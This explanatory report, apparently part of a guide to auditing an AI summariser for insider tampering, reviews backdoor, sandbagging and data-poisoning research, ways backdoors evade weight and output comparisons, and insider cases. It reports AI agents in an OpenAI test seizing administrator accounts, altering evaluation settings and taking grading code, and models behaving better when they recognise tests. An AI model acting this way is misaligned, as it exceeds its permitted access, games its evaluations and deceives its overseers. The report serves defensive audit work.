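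Knowing whose interests the model served helped the auditors more than knowing when it would act. The benefits agency is better placed than most auditors because it can list the companies that would gain from a doctored summary. Nobody could draw up such a list for a general-purpose chatbot, which might serve anyone's interests. A systematic search would have to test each company under each plausible condition. With 300 companies, ten kinds of file and 20 tests of each combination, that comes to 60,000 summaries, which software could produce and compare.

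Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, so their results of zero do not show that a reviewer with access to the weights would also have failed. They thought such a reviewer might succeed, because other researchers had detected simpler backdoors by examining a model's activations.

### Teams with different access

The best-known comparison of investigators with different levels of access is a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that rewards models during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

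The game is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. It also involved only four teams, all of which examined the same model.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute and two other organisations gave the reviewers a harder task. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the reviewers.

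The investigators first had 160 hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly judging all three harmless models to be sandbaggers. The probes had correctly flagged a sandbagger on many tasks, but they also reacted to the models' odd habits, and the investigators could not tell which readings to trust.

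The investigators then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers and exposed the one they had missed. But it also improved some harmless models, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect.

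The benefits agency could use this method by having the provider train a copy of the summariser on a few correct summaries. But training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not restore the abilities they were hiding on other tasks. The agency would therefore probably need correct summaries of the care company's own files, so it would have to suspect the company already or get correct summaries for every company in its caseload.

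### Auditing tools on 56 models

A contest between a few teams cannot show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model with different tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

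The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised the success rate to 58 per cent. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, and needed no access to the suspect model's internals.

White-box tools were less useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against confession, the investigator did nearly four points worse with them. One tool adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3 per cent because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have. The investigator also had trouble interpreting good clues. When one tool pointed to features about the format of programming contests, the investigator kept asking general questions about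 puzzles and coding, and missed that the model was cheating on programming tests.

One hidden behaviour resembles that of the doctored summariser. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped to find this. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator found the favouritism this way in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. The agency's specialist could ask the summariser to invent fraud files and check whether one company appears unusually often.

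Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure false alarms in the usual sense, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator could guess ten times. An agency examining one model, which probably has no hidden behaviour, needs to know how often the investigator would report one anyway. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might get more out of the white-box tools.

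### Searching for a trigger

A reviewer who has a model's weights but neither its training data nor a clean version of it can try possible triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters to test such searches. They assumed the reviewer knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests.

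The simplest search added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model then misbehaved. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues included the trigger among the candidates, so the experiment measured whether a reviewer would recognise a trigger they had already thought of.

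More sophisticated searches, which used the model's gradients to work out a trigger, never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings of text that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Ordinary tokens also caused false alarms. One model was supposed to refuse harmful requests, but the typical candidate trigger made it comply 53 per cent of the time. In another model, which labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random candidates changed the label.

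The weights were more useful for checking candidates than for finding them. One calculation measured how strongly each candidate disrupted the link between the prompt and the parameters behind a refusal. It removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all of the planted ones. Reviewers may also get some help from backdoors that respond to more than their intended triggers. One trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 per cent of tests.

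Hughes and colleagues also trained models to speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special phrase needed. They considered this their stealthiest attack, because someone searching through tokens would not find it unless they already suspected the target. The care company's backdoor would work in much the same way, which is another reason to test the summariser on company names instead of random words.

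### Comparing a model with a clean version

Reviewers have done better when they could see what had changed from a trusted model. Suppose the benefits agency trusts a public model, and an integrator delivers a version trained further on fraud cases. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this kind of situation on a small, 270-million-parameter model that wrote code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the code send requests to the wrong address.

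A script compared the weights before and after the extra training and listed on one page the words that the change affected most. A language model then read the page and a short description of what the training was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85 per cent) and seven of 320 clean ones (2.2 per cent), and it described the backdoor correctly every time it found one.

Comparing the models' outputs needed fewer resources and worked at least as well. Bulut ran the old and new models on six ordinary tasks, none containing the trigger, and listed the words that had become more likely. From this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and one of 160 clean ones. The output comparison had a much larger advantage on adapters, small sets of added weights that many companies train instead of changing the whole model. It exposed 41 of 48 backdoored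 adapters, while the weights page exposed none. The agency would need only grey-box access for this test, because it uses the probabilities of the model's next words.

The weights page worked best on the kind of backdoor Bulut had designed it for. Using this page, the language model flagged none of 12 models that changed a single character of the address, and only two of 16 with harmful behaviours that another AI model had proposed. A doctored summary could omit many different things, so it might leave a less obvious trace than one wrong address.

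Reviewers have more trouble finding a backdoor without a clean version of the model for comparison. In Bulut's earlier work, a language model that could analyse the weights picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only two of the 17 when it had to judge each model alone. In another study that Bulut describes, two language models examined 103 public models that nobody had deliberately altered. One reviewer flagged two of them. The other flagged one but gave no verdict on the remaining 102, so its low false-alarm rate means little.

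*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) likewise found that leading models could often identify which model was suspicious but not what it did. Astra, an AI model, identified a model poisoned during training in all ten runs. When the poisoning happened after training, Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

An attacker who expects a particular comparison can also prepare for it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods on a 4-billion-parameter model. Their best method, which compared weights, put a word that named the backdoor among its first ten results in 11 of 12 settings. But they already knew which word to look for, so they use this score to rank methods, not as a detection rate.

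Methods that compare outputs or activations depend on a faint trace that the backdoor leaves when the model processes ordinary text. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained models to suppress that trace, those methods mostly failed, but comparing weights still worked. Other changes hid the backdoor from weight comparison but not from the other methods. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so a reviewer should use at least two. Petrowitsch and colleagues also acknowledge theorems showing that some backdoors are undetectable in principle.

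Some apparent discoveries were false alarms. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger as highly in these controls as in the models with hidden behaviour. Similarly, an honest summariser trained on fraud files will have learned the names of care companies, so a strong reaction to a company's name in its weights would not show that it favours that company.

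Differences in training settings can also mislead a reviewer. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different speed from the models used to set its threshold. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. A provider that lets reviewers compare weights should therefore also supply the training settings.

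| Experiment | What the reviewer had | Hidden behaviour found | Clean models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger | Queries, without the politician's name | 0% | None |
| Lamerton and Roger | Queries and the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on the technique | None |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Queries and probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Best black-box tool, with ten guesses | 58% | Not measured |
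| Bulut | Weights before and after training | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut | Output probabilities before and after training | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the same rate the earlier calculation assumed for code, about 4 per cent of the alarms from the weights page and about 14 per cent of the alarms from the comparison of outputs would be real. An alarm is a good reason to test the model further, but it does not justify accusing the provider.

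### Training data as evidence

A reviewer might avoid some of these difficulties by looking for the material that taught the model to misbehave. Attackers have put such material into real training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model on that text, and this let users get around the model's safety restrictions.

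The earlier figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

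Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 100 million, and that a reviewer reads a random sample of 100,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 22%

One person reading a document a minute would need about ten months to read that sample, and would still have to recognise the poisoned document on seeing it. A sample with a 95 per cent chance of including a poisoned document would have to contain about 1.2 million documents, which would take the same person ten years to read. An AI monitor could read all 100 million, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, reviewers would have to check 100,000 false alarms to find the 250 poisoned documents.

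A doctored summariser might need more poisoned data than this, because gibberish is a simple response to learn. Lamerton and Roger taught a model to repeat one fixed sentence after a trigger with fewer than 1,000 examples, but teaching a secret loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, including those in which the model refused. Hidden behaviours that require more judgement may therefore involve more material for a reviewer to find.

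Their own experiment with training data was fairly encouraging. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions and had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent it was three of five, and at 3.125 per cent one of three.

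These numbers are very small, and some of the decline occurred because there was less poison to find. At the lowest concentration, a conversation chosen at random had about a 3 per cent chance of being poisoned, so the monitor still improved the odds roughly tenfold. But the share of poison in even this mixture was thousands of times higher than 250 documents in 100 million.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to like a chosen target, which was a person, country or religion, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the target and trained other models on the rest. These models still came to favour the target.

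The researchers then gave an AI filter a full description of the attack, including the target. It caught less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples and wrongly removed about the same share of clean data. The same kind of filter had caught every example of several ordinary poisoning attacks. When GPT-4.1 was trained on data designed to favour the United Kingdom, it still named the country as its favourite in 56 per cent of test questions after the informed filter had been applied, compared with 50 per cent when the researchers instead removed a tenth of the data at random.

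The two studies disagree mainly because they hid different things in the data. In Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations, the assistant openly encouraged a user to do something extreme, so a monitor could see the problem by reading a single conversation. In Draganov and colleagues' attack, each answer was harmless by itself, so a filter that judges one example at a time would find nothing wrong. The preference seems to have come from slight patterns of wording across thousands of answers. The samples looked innocent to the researchers, but they did not test whether human readers would notice anything.

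The subtle attack's success, however, depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, and in the main experiments all of it was. A stranger who can plant 250 web pages would therefore find the attack hard to use, but an insider or contractor who supplies a whole dataset could use it. When the benefits agency asks an integrator for its training data, it should also ask which person or AI model wrote each set of examples, because the bribed engineer's name on a dataset could be better evidence than anything in the text.

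Draganov and colleagues also tested the finished models by asking them directly about their favourite things. An AI judge found something odd in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger. They recommend combining records of where data came from with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

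### Models that recognise tests

All the black-box methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in deployment. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argued that this assumption was failing. Recent models can often tell that they are being tested, and some behave better when they think so. They may also recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Apollo concluded that outside evaluators need to see a model's activations, where signs of recognition may appear even if the text contains none.

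Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers deleted passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Evidence that models can recognise a test without mentioning it comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its written reasoning mentioned a test in 0.8 per cent of cases, but its activations suggested recognition in 6.5 per cent. A newer technique for translating activations into words showed signs of unspoken recognition 16 per cent of the time.

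Mythos Preview is one of several models that have speculated in their reasoning about being tested. Apollo Research also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. It therefore advises evaluators to assume that models always recognise when they are being tested, and that this affects the results of any black-box test.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to a model's unedited reasoning, its activations, and versions with weaker safety training, as well as permission to train the model further. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to use the same technique. Anthropic suppressed this awareness in two of its models and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

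There are reasonable objections to Apollo's case for access. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which a provider could permit without exposing weights or activations. Results from altered models are also hard to interpret, as the false confessions in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment showed. A model that misbehaves after someone has suppressed its awareness of tests might never misbehave in normal use. The probes in the sandbagging game gave misleading results even though the investigators had the access Apollo wants.

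Providers also worry about theft. Apollo Research replies that evaluators could work in isolated environments, but leaves the technical details for later. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it carries out such evaluations, and it wrote the article with AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI. Apollo's strongest point is probably that the companies already use these methods in their own safety tests. If a company relies on activations to show that its model is safe, an evaluator who sees only the model's answers cannot check that claim.

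The benefits agency has a cheaper way to reduce the problem. A summariser's work is easy to reproduce in a test, so the agency could prepare correct summaries of closed fraud files and then mix those files into the daily queue. The files should have the usual layout and current dates, and arrive through the same connection as the others. The model would then have few clues that it was being tested, and staff could compare its summaries with the correct ones without access to its internals.

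## Cases of insider tampering and what a review would have shown

Researchers planted the flaws in those experiments. Few cases of real insider tampering are public, and most involve simpler targets, such as training code, a system prompt or a software release. No public case involves a backdoor that an employee hid in a commercial model's weights, perhaps because nobody has tried it or because nobody has found one.

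### The intern at ByteDance

In June and July 2024, a doctoral intern at ByteDance allegedly tampered with code to disrupt a model-training research project. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company blamed the intern's anger over how the team shared its resources. Marketing-Interactive, citing an internal notice to staff, reported that the interference also used up resources.

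Rumours about the attack spread on Chinese social media that October. ByteDance said in a statement quoted by Futurism that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with the research project but had not affected its commercial products or its large models. Nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from ByteDance. The intern did not immediately reply to reporters, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

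These reports do not explain how ByteDance noticed. Someone usually notices this kind of sabotage because training runs fail or waste computing time, which leads people to investigate. To find the culprit, an investigator would compare the history of code changes with the record of which version each training job ran, which works only if everyone uses their own account.

If ByteDance's account is right, a customer who reviewed one of its products that summer would have found nothing wrong. The customer could still have asked which employees could change code that their colleagues' training runs depended on. If an intern could do so without anyone's approval, someone with a subtler aim might be able to as well. The benefits agency's bribed engineer would want the training run to look normal, so nobody would have a failed job to investigate.

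### Grok's system prompt

xAI, the developer of Grok, reported two unauthorised changes to the chatbot's system prompt within three months. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without asking anyone.

The second change came at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and users soon noticed. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had got around its code review process for prompt changes. The company promised extra checks and began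 publishing its prompts.

A log of every version of the live prompt, with the time, account and approver, would have shown both changes immediately. A reviewer who read the prompt in January would have seen neither, because they came later. But the reviewer could have asked an engineer to try changing the prompt without approval, to see whether the system allowed it. After February, a buyer could also have asked what xAI had done to prevent a repeat, though whatever it had done did not prevent the second change.

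Publishing the prompts offers limited protection, because someone who can bypass approval can change the prompt on the servers and leave the public copy unchanged. The provider could make such a change detectable by recording a hash of the live prompt with every answer, in a log that the people who edit prompts cannot alter.

Grok's strange answers appeared in public, where many people could compare them. The agency's staff would see only a normal-looking summary with one company missing. A prompt change that took a day to expose on X might go unnoticed at the agency for years.

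xAI did not disclose who made the May change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. Grok gave users its own explanation, but a chatbot is not a reliable witness to its own instructions. Outsiders have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. A reviewer with the approval log could have checked.

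### The xz release

Most Linux systems include xz Utils, a set of free tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful volunteer work on the project and became a maintainer with the right to publish releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor that could let its owner run commands on computers that accept remote logins.

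Jia Tan put most of the malicious code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A reader would have seen only scrambled data. The line that triggered the code's insertion appeared only in the release archives, as Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Andres Freund, a software engineer, had noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and he traced the delay to xz. Most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the new versions of xz outside their test releases.

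The malicious script also checked how the program was being built and acted only during the kind of automated build that Linux distributions use. A reviewer who compiled the same archive by hand would probably have got a clean program. The benefits agency's engineers should therefore rebuild the serving code with the provider's actual build procedure, not a simplified version.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line. But reviewers would have had to pick it out from many innocent differences, because C developers often generate extra files on their own computers before a release. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) examined 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on, and found that only 10 used an exact copy of the repository. It also points out that a reproducible build does not help if it starts from a compromised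 archive, since everyone who repeats it gets the same backdoor. Checking signatures would not have helped either, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each component and that a public log record every signature. The log would be more useful after an attack than before it, because Jia Tan's signatures would have looked like any other maintainer's. Requiring several reviewers would have been a bigger obstacle, though a busy colleague might well have approved a file described as a damaged archive for testing.

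*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) suggests separating the stages of a build so that one stage cannot pass hidden material from the test files to the next. This defence does not depend on anyone noticing the tampering, and the paper shows how it would have kept the xz backdoor out of the finished program.

AI tools might now find such a change in the compiled program. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarised the 79 functions that differed between a backdoored version of xz and an earlier one. Both ranked the malicious functions among the five most suspicious. GPT-5 classified the update as malicious, but GPT-5 mini classified it as harmless when working from its own summaries. The attack was famous by then, so GPT-5's training data may have helped it identify the backdoor.

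### A recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

The most prominent insider case at an AI company in 2026 involved a hidden recording device rather than software changes. On 30 September OpenAI found the encrypted device behind a television in an executive conference room. In October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on one of OpenAI's product teams, and charged him with illegally intercepting conversations (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*). His trial is due to begin on 20 January (Constantin 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*).

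The Justice Department says security cameras recorded the engineer entering the room several times without authorisation. Investigators also found that he had used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' locations. A review of OpenAI's code during those weeks would not have revealed any of this.

OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement is only as reliable as the company's access logs, because a provider that does not record who opens the weights cannot tell whether an employee accessed them improperly.

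The engineer's purpose remains in dispute. His lawyer's motion for release said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors objected that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over. If the FBI has not yet established what someone meant to do with a hidden recorder, reviewers are unlikely to work out an engineer's intent from a list of code changes.

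### Agents with administrator accounts

Software can also be an insider. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills gained administrator access to parts of its internal research systems, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's account as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

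An alert about unusual account activity exposed the agents that day, ten days after they had first acted against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's staff then removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Some of the agents had regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

A review of OpenAI's code in June might not have prevented this, because the agents exploited some flaws that nobody knew about. But comparing the list of administrator accounts with the list of staff would have revealed accounts that belonged to nobody, and comparing the live evaluation settings with the approved ones would have revealed the other change. Both comparisons are simple enough for a program to run every hour.

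The agents also prepared a change to private source code at Hugging Face, but it never became part of the product. An approval step can therefore stop an unauthorised change from an agent as well as from a person, as long as the agent cannot use an approver's account. OpenAI's agents could issue themselves valid administrator credentials, so a log that recorded only that an administrator had made a change would not have shown whether a person or an agent had made it.

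The changed settings may worry a buyer most. Providers often support their claims about a model with test results, which mean little if the model can alter the test. The benefits agency should ask whether the agents that take a test can access the computers that score it.

According to OpenAI's report, one agent's objective was to complete its assigned test, which is very different from the bribed engineer's motive. But the same access would have been just as useful for a worse purpose. Providers now use agents for much of their programming, so a list of who can change the product is incomplete without them.

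### Volkswagen's test mode

At Volkswagen, supervisors authorised a hidden function themselves, whereas the companies in the earlier cases said their insiders had acted without approval. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully reduced pollution only during the test.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both models had passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before admitting the deception to regulators in September 2015.

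Moritz Contag and colleagues later analysed the engine-control program and explained the mechanism in *How They Did It* (2017). The program compared the distance the car had covered with the distance expected at that point in an official test. If the two matched, it used the cleaner settings. The name of the function that did this suggested that it reduced noise. Bosch, the supplier, had written the code, and Volkswagen activated it by filling in the values. The researchers then built a tool that searched for the same pattern and flagged more than 400 of about 900 versions of the program.

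Before the cars went on sale, a reviewer with only Bosch's code would have seen an option that might never do anything, much like the scoring code that X published with every weighting set to zero. A reviewer who also had Volkswagen's values could have recognised the official test, but only by thinking to compare the values with it. Contag and colleagues already knew that the cars cheated when they analysed the code.

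The road tests required a car, measuring equipment and conditions that the software did not recognise as a test, but not the code or a theory about how the cheating worked. Mixing closed fraud files into the benefits agency's daily queue is a similar test, but the agency has to include a file on the right company, whereas any long enough drive would have exposed the Volkswagens.

### Why executives are the hardest case

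Reviewers usually detect an insider by finding a mismatch between what the company approved and what somebody did. For example, the change to Grok's prompt had no proper approval, and the xz archive did not match the repository. If an executive orders a change, there may be no mismatch, because the change has a stated reason, two approvers and a valid signature. Volkswagen could have passed a strict check of its approvals, since the people responsible for approving the software took part in the deception.

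An executive can also influence the review by choosing which files the reviewers see and which engineers they meet. Employees who know about a problem may be afraid to mention it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", and defended the decision after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. That dispute was not about tampering, and the company may have had good grounds. But an engineer at any provider who read about it might be more careful about what to tell an outside reviewer.

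Records are also less safe when the person under suspicion runs the company, because a chief executive may be able to have logs deleted that engineers cannot edit. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to obstructing justice as well as to conspiracy, because employees had destroyed documents.

Volkswagen's deception required many people to keep quiet. AI agents could reduce the number of people needed for this kind of deception. An executive who once needed help from a data engineer, a training engineer and a release manager to tamper with a model might in future need only an agent with all three sets of permissions. Nobody has documented such a case, but because of this risk, an agent's access deserves more scrutiny than the same access spread across several employees.

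The most useful protections are therefore those the executive does not control. An outside party could hold a copy of the logs, or one of the keys needed to sign a release. The provider could report every waived rule to its board and to the buyer. These measures would slow urgent repairs, so a provider might reasonably ask to apply some of them only after the repair. The agency can also keep reading one file in twenty in full, which no executive at the provider can stop.

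### What to ask for

A review can show whether one person acting alone can change the code, prompts, data or weights, whether the provider signs and logs each change, and who can override the rules. The checklist below pairs common weaknesses with the records that reveal them.

| Weakness | Record that reveals it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| One person can alter training code | Code history, matched with the version each training job ran | A job ran code that nobody else approved |
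| One person can add training data | List of datasets with the contributor, approver and hash of each | A dataset changed after its approval |
| One person can replace the weights | Signed release records, and the hash of the model in use | The two hashes differ |
| One person can edit the live prompt or settings | Log of every live version, with the account and approver | A change has no approver |
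| The release differs from the reviewed code | File-by-file comparison of the release with the repository | Nobody can explain an extra file |
| Staff can erase their tracks | Permissions on the log store, and a copy held elsewhere | The people in the log can also edit it |
| Old access still works | List of active accounts and keys, with owners and expiry dates | An account has no current owner |
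| Agents have the same powers as staff | Each agent's permissions, and a log that separates agents from people | An agent can approve its own change |
| Managers can override controls | Register of every waiver and emergency change | The person who asked for a waiver also granted it |
| Nobody watches the alerts | Past alerts, with the time until someone responded | Alerts stay open for days |

Reviewers should compare these records with each other, since a single record can be complete and still misleading. Suppose the provider made 5,000 changes last year and somebody skipped the approval step for 2 per cent of them. A random sample of 150 changes would include at least one unapproved change about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If the bribed engineer skipped the step only once, the same sample would have a 3 per cent chance of including that change. The benefits agency's engineers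 should therefore write a short script to match all 5,000 changes with their approvals, and use the sample only to check whether the approvers read what they approved.

The script will miss any change that left no log entry. To look for those changes, the engineers can take the hash of the live model, the text of the live prompt and the current list of accounts, and ask the provider to show the approved change behind each.

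A test of the controls may be more convincing than any document. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which intelligence agencies' teams test the security of AI companies' infrastructure. The agency could arrange a much smaller exercise with the provider's consent. A trusted engineer would try to make a harmless, unapproved change, such as adding a blank line to the summariser's prompt. The staff who watch for alerts would not be told about the test. The agency would learn whether the system blocked the change and, if not, how long it took anyone to notice.

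A clean result would not show that every engineer is honest, because past records cannot show whether an engineer would take a bribe in the future. Two engineers could also agree to approve each other's changes, which would comply with a two-person rule but defeat its purpose. The reviewers might therefore check whether the same pairs approve each other's work unusually often. This happens in small teams for innocent reasons, so it justifies a question more than an accusation.

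The contract should also cover changes after the reviewers leave, since someone could make an unauthorised change the following week. The provider could send the agency a monthly record of changes to the model, prompt, settings and accounts, including who approved each one. The agency should give this record to someone who knows which companies are under investigation and would notice if one of them appeared on the list of cleared companies.
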